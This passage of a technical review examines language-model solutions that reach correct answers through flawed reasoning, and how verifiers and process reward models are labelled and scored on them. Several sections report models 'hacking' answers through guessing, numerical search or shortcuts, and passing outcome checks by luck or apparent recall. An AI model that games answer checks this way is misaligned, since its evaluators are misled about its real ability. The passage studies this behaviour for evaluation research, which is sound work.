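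Wang and colleagues had much less success with GPT-4o and two open models, which were all poor at detecting the flaws in their 453 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a stronger model, but the prompts also differed. Mang and colleagues gave Gemini the reference answer and descriptions of six types of flaw, and asked it to explain any error. Wang and colleagues gave no reference answer, told the judge to disregard minor errors and asked for only "True" or "False". A validation result therefore applies to the particular model and prompt tested, on problems like those in the sample.

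A judge's mistakes can also follow a pattern. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports that verifiers that write out their reasoning tend to accept flawed solutions, the reverse of Gemini's strictness. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini as a judge of deliberately altered steps. The steps it wrongly accepted were more likely to contain procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute", while the steps it caught were more likely to contain fractions, roots and other expressions it could check. A test set labelled by such a judge would include too few flawed steps with procedural wording, so the verifiers tested on it would look better than they are.

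Guo and colleagues add that a judge can miss errors when it shares the weaknesses of the model it assesses, so it should preferably come from a different model family. Human labels also need to be independent. Mang and colleagues let their annotators use search engines and large language models, which could have inflated the agreement between human and machine labels.

### When the judge knows that the answer is right

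When a set contains only solutions with correct final answers, annotators know that every answer is right and may read less carefully. Reference solutions help them understand the problem but also confirm the answer.

Some evidence from outside mathematics suggests that people judge reasoning by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning about moral questions, some with planted errors. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had detected an error. When the verdict was wrong by the dataset's standard, they reported more errors, even in chains that had none. They were also worse at noticing omissions than contradictions or invented facts. This is a concern because missing justifications are common in flawed solutions with correct answers. However, moral verdicts are more open to dispute than mathematical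 answers, and trained annotators may be more careful than these participants.

Fan and colleagues tested whether seeing labels from three language models had biased their annotators by having a separate group relabel 100 records without them. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.06 percent of steps, compared with 89.1 percent agreement between the original annotators. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model labels mostly made the task easier and introduced little bias. The five-point drop would also be expected if the model labels had led the original annotators to choose the same labels more often. Comparing how often each group agreed with the three models would help to distinguish these explanations.

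*LLMs cannot spot math errors* reports that language models struggle to locate the first mistake in a wrong solution even when they are given a reference solution. In Mang and colleagues' test, however, Gemini missed only 3 percent of the flawed solutions, even though it was told that the answers were right. They asked it why a faulty method had still produced the correct answer, which may have kept it looking for faults.

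None of these experiments compares mathematical annotators who know that the answer is right with annotators who do not. Researchers could easily make this comparison by giving two groups the same solutions and showing the reference answer to only one. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) does this with language models, running the same prompts with and without the correct answer. Until someone has done so with human experts, it is sensible to have them label the steps before they see the reference answer. Researchers can also mix in a few solutions that reach the right answer despite inserted errors, and count how many the annotators miss.

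### What formal proof checking can add

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Wang and colleagues point out that a formal proof avoids the problem of right answers reached through wrong reasoning, but that ordinary mathematics is hard to translate into formal language.

Translating single steps into a proof assistant's language could help with labelling. If a solution goes from x² = 2x to x = 2, the proof assistant will require a proof that x is not zero, a condition the solution omitted. If the translated step has a counterexample, the step is false, and annotators don't need to debate its label.

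A formal proof can show that a step is true without showing that the written solution justifies it, because whoever translates the step may supply a reason the solution left out. A failed check may only mean that nobody found a proof. Formal checking is therefore best at catching false steps and confirming controls, and people still have to decide whether the written argument is complete.

### How many cases a test needs

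The 7 GSM8K solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are too few to measure a verifier well, since each one changes the score by 14 percentage points. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for a hypothetical verifier that catches about 71 percent of the flaws in each set. These are Wilson intervals, which work reasonably well for small samples.

| Problem set | Flawed right-answer solutions | Effect of one case | Caught | 95% interval |
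|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 | 14.3 points | 5 | 36–92% |
| MATH | 94 | 1.1 points | 67 | 61–79% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 | 0.6 points | 115 | 64–78% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 | 0.4 points | 185 | 66–77% |
| All four | 521 | 0.2 points | 372 | 67–75% |

Even if a verifier scored perfectly on the GSM8K cases, the interval for its accuracy would run from 65 to 100 percent. Pooling the four sets narrows the interval, but half of the pooled cases come from Omni-MATH, so the result mostly reflects performance on very hard problems.

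Researchers can choose the size of a new set using the approximate margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of flaws caught and n is the number of flawed solutions. When p is one half, which gives the widest margin, a margin of 10 points requires about 96 flawed solutions and a margin of 5 points about 384. At the rate found on Omni-MATH, annotators would have to label about 740 right-answer solutions to find 384 flawed ones. At the GSM8K rate, they would have to label about 11,000. Discarding 30 percent of the solutions would raise these numbers to about 1,060 and 15,700, and at least three experts would have to read each solution.

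Comparing two verifiers takes fewer cases if both judge the same solutions. Suppose one catches 70 percent of flaws and the other 80 percent, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would need about 290 flawed solutions for each verifier if they used separate sets, but only about 155 in total if both verifiers judged the same set and gave different verdicts on a fifth of the cases.

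These calculations treat the cases as independent, but several solutions to one problem often contain the same mistake. With m solutions per problem and a correlation of r between a verifier's results on them, the effective sample size is n divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. If m is 4 and r is 0.5, 259 solutions carry about as much information as 104 independent ones. Extra problems therefore add more information than extra solutions to the same problems. The number of sound controls must be calculated in the same way, because a handful would give an equally imprecise estimate of the verifier's false alarm rate.

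## How often these solutions occur

Published estimates of the share of correct answers that come from flawed reasoning range from about 1 percent to 100 percent. Much of this spread comes from differences in how hard the problems were and what the annotators counted as a flaw. Each figure is also specific to the models and year studied.

### Competition mathematics

In 2025, Zheng and colleagues reported flaws in 3.5 percent of solutions that reached the right answer on GSM8K's grade-school problems, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from Qwen and Llama models released by the end of 2024. For every model, the share was higher on harder problems, and no model was much worse than the others.

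The solutions were chosen so that not too many came from either the strongest or the weakest models, so these rates describe a mixture of models rather than any single one. The rates may also be too low, because discarding disputed solutions probably removed more flawed ones than sound ones.

In a January 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues used a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, to generate eight solutions to each problem in the same four sources. They randomly selected solutions with correct final answers and had people check them. Flaws were again more common on the harder problems.

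The pattern also appeared in an earlier model, Minerva. Its developers sampled 100 solutions, 20 from each of MATH's five difficulty levels. In 2022 they estimated that 8 percent of the model's correct answers had flawed reasoning overall, and 30 percent at the hardest level. The 30 percent estimate is based on at most 20 solutions.

Models trained to reason at length also produce these solutions. In June 2025, Guo and colleagues reported on attempts by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B at 146 competition problems with definite answers. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those solutions (49.6 percent) had sound reasoning. Annotators accepted the reasoning behind none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. With only 13 cases, the true share of sound solutions could be as high as 23 percent.

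Mang and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind 152 of 403 correct answers (38 percent) from the 4-billion-parameter model they had trained on outcome rewards in 2025. The table compares the human-labelled results. The rows for Mang and colleagues also include solutions from their second model, which they rewarded for its reasoning.

| Problems | Labelled by | Right answers checked | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
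| GSM8K | Zheng and colleagues | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Zheng and colleagues | 500 | 18.8% |
| MATH | Mang and colleagues | 316 | 13.9% |
| AMC | Mang and colleagues | 236 | 45.3% |
| AIME | Mang and colleagues | 71 | 40.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Zheng and colleagues | 500 | 32.2% |
| OlympiadBench | Mang and colleagues | 236 | 52.5% |
| Omni-MATH | Zheng and colleagues | 500 | 51.8% |
| OpenMathReasoning | Guo and colleagues | 52 | 42.3% |
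| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | Guo and colleagues | 52 | 46.2% |
| IMO | Guo and colleagues | 13 | 100% |

Guo and colleagues write at one point that 57.7 percent of the OpenMathReasoning solutions were flawed, but their table gives 57.7 percent as the share with sound reasoning.

The two results for OlympiadBench differ by 20 points. Mang and colleagues count even a missing remark as a flaw, and they used small models, so either the strict rules or the small models could explain the gap. The rate of flawed solutions also rises less regularly with difficulty than the figures from Zheng and colleagues suggest. AIME is harder than AMC but has a slightly lower rate, although 71 solutions are too few to be sure which rate is higher.

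The type of model may also matter. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that on AIME problems, general-purpose Llama models reached correct answers through flawed reasoning much more often than Qwen models specialised in mathematics. Even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a Llama model with 70 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Zheng and colleagues that no model stood out. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues checked only the solution that a reward model had selected from 256 samples, and the reward model came from the same Qwen family as the specialised models.

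### A test of stronger models on selected problems

Mang and colleagues also tried four leading models, in the versions available in September 2025, on the 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. Each model answered each question once, and people read the solutions.

| Model | Right answers | Flawed among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
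| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These are not general rates, because the selection favours problems whose answers flawed reasoning can reach. It leaves out problems that the small model could solve properly and problems whose answers it never reached. A random set of competition problems would contain many of both.

The samples are also small, so the 95 percent intervals are wide, running from about 5 to 31 percent for GPT-5 and from 30 to 67 percent for o4-mini. Still, the test shows that much stronger models can go wrong on the same questions. In one question about two rectangles with the points D, E, C and F on a single line, all four models overlooked that the points could lie in different orders.

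### Physics, chemistry and tool use

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. The models gave the right answer in 154 of 237 solutions, and 24 of those 154 (16 percent) contained a false step.

Of the 24 errors, eight were repaired or were in attempts that the model abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the conclusion. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions. The rate is 16 percent if every false step counts, 10 percent without the abandoned and repaired errors, and about 1 percent if only failures of the main argument count.

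These figures leave out a common flaw, plausible claims that the model did not justify. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing justification alone as an error, so they passed many of the gaps that Guo and colleagues or Mang and colleagues would flag. The labels are also uncertain. Physicists read 174 of the solutions, language models separately debated all 237, and the lead author settled the disagreements. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error for 79 percent of the solutions that both had labelled.

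In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call a solution "hacked" if it reaches the right answer by guessing, numerical search or another shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem is supposed to test. They examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In results from August 2026, the share of right answers that were hacked was 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0 percent for GPT-5.5, 23.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1 percent for the much older GPT-4.1.

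A hacked solution can be sound. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the task was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested the odd numbers nearby and found six primes with the right product. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so this search proves the answer if the calculations are correct, and a step verifier should accept it. Conversely, a harmless algebra slip is a flaw, but Ren and colleagues would not count it as a hack.

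A panel of three language models decided which solutions were hacked. Measured against expert labels, the panel caught 61 percent of hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the others. Ren and colleagues conclude that their reported rates of hacking are lower bounds, but this follows only if hacking is common. At those error rates, the panel would overcount whenever the true share was below about 30 percent, because its false alarms would outnumber its misses. The false alarm rate must vary, since the panel flagged only 2.2 percent of solutions to easy problems. A result such as 21 percent could therefore be too high or too low.

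Another reason Gemini's figure is low is that Gemini was one of the three judges and could not vote on its own solutions, so the other two judges had to agree before a solution counted as hacked. For GPT-5.5, which was not a judge, two votes out of three were enough.

Shortcuts were also more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2.2 percent of solutions to easy problems, 28.3 percent of solutions to contest problems and 37.4 percent of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam problems. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, so they are not comparable with the rates among right answers.

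Faulty reference answers complicate all measurements on very hard questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found flaws in all six physics benchmarks they audited, including incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. When a reference is wrong, a sound solution is marked wrong and drops out of the calculation. A solution that matches the wrong reference must contain an error, yet it counts as a right answer with flawed reasoning. Both effects raise the measured share of right answers with flawed reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues limited the problem by reviewing their 79 questions first and correcting 14 of the reference answers.

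For tool use, the available figures are percentages of steps that were wrong. In 2026, Fan and colleagues published step labels for runs by five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In successful runs, 14.0 percent of steps were wrong on HotPotQA, where models search for facts and combine them, and 12.4 percent on GAIA, which has harder research tasks. The figures were 8.0 percent on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and 3.8 percent on BFCL, which tests calls to software functions.

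Successful GAIA runs had 4.0 steps on average, so if the percentage pools all their steps, they averaged about half a wrong step each. In that case, at most about half of the runs contained an error, and probably fewer did, because wrong steps tend to occur in groups. The same calculation for τ²-Bench gives one wrong step per run, which sets no useful limit on the share of runs affected.

In programming, tests take the place of a reference answer, and a faulty program can pass if the tests are incomplete. Wang and colleagues cite Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), who found that with such imperfect checks, true accuracy can fall as a model makes more attempts. That result does not give the share of passing programs that are faulty.

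### Why the share rises with difficulty

A short calculation shows why harder problems have more of these solutions. Let s be the share of a model's solutions with sound reasoning, a the chance that a sound solution has the right answer, and b the chance that a flawed solution has the right answer. Out of all solutions, a share sa is sound and right, and a share (1 − s)b is flawed and right. Therefore:

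flawed share among right answers = (1 − s)b / (sa + (1 − s)b)

The next table uses a = 0.95 and b = 0.1. The value of a is slightly below 1 to allow for wrong reference answers and mistakes in reading the final answer.

| Sound solutions (s) | Right answers | Flawed share among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 1% |
| 60% | 61% | 7% |
| 30% | 36% | 20% |
| 5% | 14% | 67% |

In every row, one flawed attempt in ten reaches the correct answer. Flawed solutions make up a larger share of correct answers as sound solutions become rarer. This share can therefore be low on easy problems and very high on hard ones without any change in how a model reasons.

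The counts from Guo and colleagues and from Yeadon and colleagues allow estimates of s and b from real solutions, assuming every wrong answer came from flawed reasoning. The benchmark of Zheng and colleagues is unsuitable for this because they balanced it by answer.

| Problems | Solutions | Sound (s) | Right answers among flawed solutions (b) | Flawed share among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
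| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 54% | 22 of 26 (85%) | 42% |
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 47% | 24 of 31 (77%) | 46% |
| IMO | 31 | 0% | 13 of 31 (42%) | 100% |
| Physics, Humanity's Last Exam | 237 | 55% | 24 of 107 (22%) | 16% |

All these values of b are well above 0.1. Flawed solutions reached the right answer 42 percent of the time on the IMO problems, compared with 77 percent on the preliminary round. But the share of right answers that came from flawed solutions rose from 46 percent on the preliminary round to 100 percent on the IMO problems, because none of the IMO solutions were sound.

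The definition of a flaw also affects b. If annotators count small gaps as flaws, many solutions with right answers move from the sound group to the flawed group, which lowers s and raises b. This may be one reason b is so much higher for Guo and colleagues than for the physics questions.

A similar calculation works for the shortcuts that Ren and colleagues studied. GPT-4.1 took shortcuts in 60 percent of its solutions, and 7 percent of those had the right answer, compared with 14 percent of the rest. GPT-5.5 took shortcuts in only 22 percent of its solutions, but 46 percent of those had the right answer, compared with 49 percent of the rest. Better models can therefore have a higher b, which partly cancels the benefit of a higher s. The panel's mistakes affect these estimates too.

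### Guessable answers and harmless errors

Flawed reasoning often reaches the right answer when there are few plausible answers to choose from. With two options, an irrelevant argument has about an even chance of reaching the right one. One of the physics questions asked, in part, whether a frequency goes up or down when a mute is fitted to a violin bridge. The model argued that an amplitude would fall and answered "down". The frequency also falls, so the answer was correct.

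Flawed reasoning can also produce the right answer when the answer is a count. In another physics question, the model had to count how many of a system's eigenvalues (characteristic values of an equation) were below 14. It wrongly claimed that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

Mang and colleagues give an example from mathematics in which the answer is 1. The problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude Sonnet 4 found one pair by trial, failed to find another, and stated that there was only one. A proof takes a few lines. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so:

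- 1 + 2a ≥ 2√(2a)
- 2 + 2b ≥ 4√b
- 2a + b ≥ 2√(2ab)

Multiplying these shows that the left side is always at least 32ab. The two sides are equal only if a = 1/2 and b = 1, so there is exactly one pair. The model gave the same answer, but its search did not rule out a second pair.

Ren and colleagues found some evidence that the form of the answer affects how often these solutions occur across whole benchmarks. The panel flagged 16 percent of solutions on PHYBench, a physics benchmark, but 42 percent on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, even though PHYBench is also among the hardest sets. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than symbolic formulas, but they treat this only as a possible explanation because the benchmarks differ in other ways.

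They also tested prompts that forbid shortcuts and allow the model to decline to answer. Across three strong models, the strictest prompt cut reported accuracy from 41.5 to 33.3 percent. The share of solutions that were both right and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from shortcuts, though the prompt also made the models give up on some problems they could have solved properly.

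Errors that never affect the answer also raise b. They account for 22 of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers in the physics study, if abandoned and repaired attempts are included. Guessing is unlikely to explain most of those cases, because the rest of the solution supported the answer.

### Recalling a known answer

A model might also reach the correct answer because it has seen it before. Mang and colleagues looked into this while trying to explain miracle steps, the sudden jumps to a correct expression. They had the model give only a final answer, without written reasoning. They used beam search, which repeatedly extends the most probable partial outputs, to produce its 64 most likely answers, and checked whether the correct one was among them.

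The list contained the right answer for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. It did so for 83 percent of problems on which the model had produced miracle steps and 63 percent of those on which its solutions had other types of flaw. The model could therefore often produce the right answer without a derivation, especially where its written solutions had jumped to that answer.

Mang and colleagues consider memorisation a likely contributor. They doubt that the problems were easy, because the model solved fewer than 20 percent of competition-level ones on its first attempt even when it wrote out its reasoning. They also doubt that it was guessing from a short list of possible answers, because it did about equally well on AIME, where answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and on OlympiadBench, where they include functions, intervals and algebraic expressions.

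One of their examples suggests a different explanation. For an AIME problem with the answer 809, the candidates included 1012, 675, 1350, 506, 1518 and 404, which are all close to simple fractions of 2024, such as a half, a third and two thirds. The problem asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 let the second player win a game with tokens. Two in every five do, and two fifths of 2024 is about 809, so a model could put 809 on its list by trying simple fractions of 2024, without having seen the answer. Three of these six candidates cannot be remembered AIME answers, because AIME answers are never above 999.

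A list of 64 answers is also a lenient test, since a written solution must give just one. The gap between 83 and 63 percent could also come from differences between the problems. If some answers are easier to estimate, they will appear on the list more often and be easier to jump to in the middle of a failed derivation. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link with memorisation is only a correlation.

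Changing the numbers in a problem would be a better test, because a remembered answer would then be wrong. In 2022, Minerva's developers altered the wording or numbers in twenty problems the model had solved, and found no clear sign that it did better on the originals. That result is weak evidence about newer models, which have trained on far more material. Using problems written after a model's training data was collected would avoid remembered answers altogether.

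### How repeated sampling inflates scores

Researchers often measure a model's potential with pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled solutions has the right answer. Under this measure, a small chance of getting the right answer without sound reasoning matters much more. If a model cannot reason its way through a problem but each attempt has a chance b of getting the right answer, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − b)^N. With b = 0.01 and N = 256, this is 92 percent.

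With enough attempts, even random guessing often finds the correct answer. A random whole number from 0 to 999 has a one in a thousand chance of matching an AIME answer, but 1,024 such guesses have a 64 percent chance of including it. The outcome-trained model of Mang and colleagues had a pass@1024 score of about 58 percent on the 2024 AIME. The score fell to 26.7 percent when Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to accept the reasoning. The model was not guessing at random, but with 1,024 attempts it could easily reach a correct answer by luck.

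Wang and colleagues compared pass@N with best-of-N on Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct's solutions to 90 AIME problems. Pass@N was far higher when only the final answers counted. The gap was smaller after people had checked the reasoning, because flawed reasoning was more common among the correct answers counted by pass@N than among those counted by best-of-N.

If many of the additional right answers have flawed reasoning, a perfect step verifier would reject them, so it would bring a smaller improvement than the gap between the two scores. Developers who read the gap as the possible improvement would then overestimate it.

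The formula for the flawed share explains why flawed solutions inflate pass@N more. As N grows, the additional problems counted as solved are ones the model rarely answers correctly. Sound solutions to these problems are rare or absent, so a lone right answer is likely to come from flawed reasoning. Minerva's developers saw this in 2022, when the model scored 84.5 percent on MATH at pass@256. They looked at problems where the majority vote was wrong but a single sample had the right answer, and estimated that about 30 percent of those samples had flawed reasoning. After allowing for such cases, they estimated that the true score was above 68 percent.

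Correct answers with flawed reasoning still occur when one solution is selected from several. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with and without human checks of the reasoning. Under best-of-N, both measures rose with N, but the gap between them remained. The same was true when a PRM guided the search step by step.

Checking the reasoning of every sample gives a more realistic pass@N, but the judge's mistakes accumulate across samples. Gemini passed about 3 percent of the flawed solutions in the human-labelled set. If a problem has 30 flawed solutions with the right answer and Gemini's mistakes are independent, it has a 60 percent chance of passing at least one and counting the problem as solved.

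## Scoring a verifier on these cases

Suppose a five-step solution reaches the right final answer despite a flaw in the third step, and a PRM scores the steps 0.97, 0.94, 0.41, 0.88 and 0.96. The third step has by far the lowest score, but whether the verifier catches the flaw depends on how researchers turn the five scores into a verdict.

### From step scores to a verdict

The simplest method is to reject every step that scores below a threshold. Under the first-error rule, the verifier's answer is the earliest rejected step. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier finds the flaw in step 3. At 0.4 it would accept the whole solution, and at 0.95 it would reject step 2, which is sound.

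Best-of-N needs one number for each solution, so researchers combine the step scores. The table applies three common rules to the flawed solution and to an invented sound solution to the same problem, whose step scores are 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91.

| Rule | Flawed solution | Sound solution | Solution chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores | 0.32 | 0.67 | Sound |
| Lowest score | 0.41 | 0.90 | Sound |
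| Last score | 0.96 | 0.91 | Flawed |

Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions. A sound 20-step solution scoring 0.94 on each step gets 0.29, which is lower than the flawed solution's 0.32. *SCAN* (2025) uses the lowest step score instead, which avoids this problem, but one mistakenly low step score can give a sound solution a low score overall. Guo and colleagues have their verifier give each step a 1 or a 0 and multiply the results. The product then equals the lowest score, and a solution passes only if every step does.

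Using the last step's score makes sense only if the PRM counts earlier errors when it scores later steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains its verifier to judge everything up to the current step, so its scores should stay low after step 3. In examples from *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), one PRM's scores drop at the first error and stay low, while another may give high scores again after a fatal error.

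*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds this memory into the PRM. For each step, the PRM estimates the chance that the step breaks a valid argument and the chance that it repairs a broken one. Suppose the argument is valid with probability 0.92 after step 2. The chance of breaking it is 0.6 at step 3 and 0.03 at each of steps 4 and 5, and the chance of repairing it is 0.05 at each of the three steps. The final score is about 0.41 instead of 0.96, so it still reflects the flaw. A clear repair would raise the score, which suits researchers who don't penalize repaired errors.

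Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained with Monte Carlo labelling, while the product of the step scores or the lowest step score worked best for PRMs trained on labels from people or language models. They judged each scoring rule by how often best-of-N chose a correct answer, so their comparison doesn't show which rule is best at rejecting solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

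Critics usually give their verdicts in words, and they can be more or less strict. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* suggests that a critic's tendency to accept or reject a step is present in its internal state just before it starts writing about that step. Shifting this state in the strict direction made one critic catch an error it had accepted, and shifting it the other way made it accept a correct step it had rejected. Researchers can get a score from a critic by asking for one, as Yeadon and colleagues did when they requested the probability of an error from 0 to 100, or by sampling several verdicts and counting the rejections.

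### Where the threshold comes from

Researchers should choose the threshold using problems that are not in the test. In the example, any threshold above 0.41 and up to 0.94 gives the right answer. Someone who saw the scores first could pick a threshold in that range and report a perfect result, but the same threshold might fail on the next solution.

Zheng and colleagues tested two Skywork PRMs that needed a threshold. For each, they chose the threshold that scored highest on the GSM8K part of their benchmark and used it on all four parts. The three harder parts are thus a fair test of that threshold, but the GSM8K result is somewhat inflated. Only 7 GSM8K solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, so these cases had almost no influence on the choice of threshold.

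A threshold chosen on easy problems may not suit hard ones. The smaller Skywork PRM rejected 67.2 percent of the sound Omni-MATH solutions with the GSM8K threshold and 41.5 percent with the threshold that worked best on Omni-MATH. Its overall score rose only from 19.2 to 22.6, because it located 14 percent of the errors with both thresholds and the scoring formula gives most weight to the weaker of the two results.

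The step rule can also be tuned. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, considered rules that reject a step when the score falls sharply from the previous step, measured as a difference or a ratio. In the running example, the fall from 0.94 to 0.41 would be large by either measure. Nikulkov chose both the rule and the threshold on GSM8K, and each extra choice further inflates a GSM8K score.

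A better set for choosing the threshold would contain flawed solutions that reach the right answer and sound solutions as controls, all for problems about as hard as those in the test. Developers can then decide how many false alarms they will tolerate and pick the threshold that catches the most flaws within that limit.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what a reader needs to know. Researchers should calculate all of them on solutions with right answers only.

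- Detection is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier rejects at least one step. It equals 1 − f, where f is the share of flawed solutions that the verifier passes.
- Location accuracy is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the first wrong step.
- The false alarm rate is the share of sound solutions that the verifier rejects.
- Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs, each made up of a sound and a flawed solution to the same problem, in which the sound one scores higher. A tie counts as half.

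One minus location accuracy differs from f because it also counts flawed solutions that the verifier rejects at the wrong step. If the PRM in the example had scored step 2 at 0.48, it would have rejected the solution at that step under a threshold of 0.5. The verifier would have detected a flaw without locating it, which would lower location accuracy but not add to f.

One minus the published location accuracy gives only an upper limit on f, and it can be much too high. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models check their physics solutions, 107 of which contained an error. When the models did not see the reference answer, they named the right step in 26.1 percent of cases, an earlier step in 14.7 percent and a later one in 20.9 percent. They missed the error in the remaining 38.3 percent. One minus location accuracy would put f at 74 percent, nearly twice the true figure.

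The more important measure depends on the use. In best-of-N selection or training, a solution rejected at the wrong step is still rejected, so f is the relevant number. A tutoring program has to show the student where the mistake is, so it needs location accuracy.

A verifier can catch most flawed solutions by rejecting nearly everything, so its detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the eight models, rejected 97.2 percent of the flawed solutions but also 92.2 percent of the sound ones. Yeadon and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions rejected and the share of sound solutions passed. Guessing gives 50 percent on average, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 52.5 percent.

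Longer sound solutions are also more likely to trigger a false alarm. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3 percent of sound steps, independently of one another, it will reject about 26 percent of sound ten-step solutions. The controls should therefore be about as long as the flawed solutions. Recording where the false alarms occur also helps. *LUCID* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini underrated long steps and late steps. Its ratings were furthest off for restatements in the last fifth of a solution, where they were 43.9 percentage points too low. A verifier with this bias would often reject a sound solution at the step that restates the answer.

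Some researchers may want to credit a near miss, since two neighbouring steps can both be defensible as the first error. Yeadon and colleagues tested a lenient rule that accepted any step within one of the labelled step. When the verifier was not given the reference answer, this rule raised location accuracy by 11.1 points, but it raised the accuracy expected from naming steps at random by 13.6 points. After they corrected for chance, the rule made almost no difference.

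Ranking accuracy needs no threshold. In the earlier table, the product and the lowest score rank the pair correctly, but the last score does not. Ranking accuracy can't replace f, though, because a verifier that scored every sound solution 0.98 and every flawed one 0.96 would rank them perfectly and still pass them all at a threshold of 0.5.

### How a pooled score hides the weakness

The official score on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark is an F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies (twice their product divided by their sum). The first is the share of erroneous solutions in which the verifier correctly locates the error, and the second is the share of sound solutions it passes. This score is not comparable to the F1 used earlier to check Gemini's labels, which combined precision and recall.

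An answer checker, which reads none of the steps, can't raise a false alarm on this benchmark because all the sound solutions have right answers. The table shows the F1 it would get if it only had to reject erroneous solutions, without identifying the faulty step.

| Problem set | Erroneous solutions rejected | Sound solutions passed | F1 | Flawed right-answer solutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
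| GSM8K | 200 of 207 | 193 of 193 | 98% | 0 of 7 |
| MATH | 500 of 594 | 406 of 406 | 91% | 0 of 94 |
| OlympiadBench | 500 of 661 | 339 of 339 | 86% | 0 of 161 |
| Omni-MATH | 500 of 759 | 241 of 241 | 79% | 0 of 259 |

A high official score is harder to get because the checker must locate the error. If it picked a step at random whenever the answer was wrong, its F1 on Omni-MATH would be only about 14 percent.

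But the figures in the table are also the highest official scores a verifier can get if it locates every error in wrong-answer solutions and misses every flaw behind a right answer. A verifier could therefore have an official F1 of 75 percent on Omni-MATH without catching any of the 259 cases. Of the models Zheng and colleagues tested, only OpenAI's o1-mini exceeded any of these maximums, on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For the others, researchers have to check the results on flawed right-answer solutions separately.

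*VeryTrace* (2026) reports that its verifier accepted 9.7 percent of erroneous solutions and rejected 11.4 percent of sound ones on the GSM8K part. The baseline answer checker would accept 3.4 percent and reject none. The verifier may still be useful because reference answers are often unavailable, but GSM8K has too few solutions that reach correct answers through flawed reasoning to show what reading the steps adds.

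In the physics study, a checker that compared only final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 88.8 percent, but it would miss all 24 solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. The best of the eight models, Claude Fable 5, reached 84.4 percent without seeing the reference answer.

Best-of-N accuracy can also hide the weakness. Gan and colleagues trained one version of their PRM only on whether final answers were right. Its best-of-N accuracy was 74.2 percent, close to the full version's 74.4 percent, but it scored 9.6 points lower than the full version on the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues.

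### Testing whether a verifier relies on the answer

Separate scores show how often a verifier misses these flaws, but not whether the correct final answer caused the misses. Researchers can test this by changing the answer, or the information the verifier is given about it, while keeping the flawed step the same.

One option is to remove the final step, along with any earlier statement of the answer. In the running example, removing step 5 changes the last score from 0.96 to 0.88 and the product from 0.32 to 0.33, while the lowest score remains 0.41. For most PRMs, the removal can't change the score of step 3. Nikulkov explains that models of this type process text in order, so the score at any point depends only on the text up to that point. For these PRMs, the removal tests the rule for combining scores, not the PRM's judgment of the flawed step.

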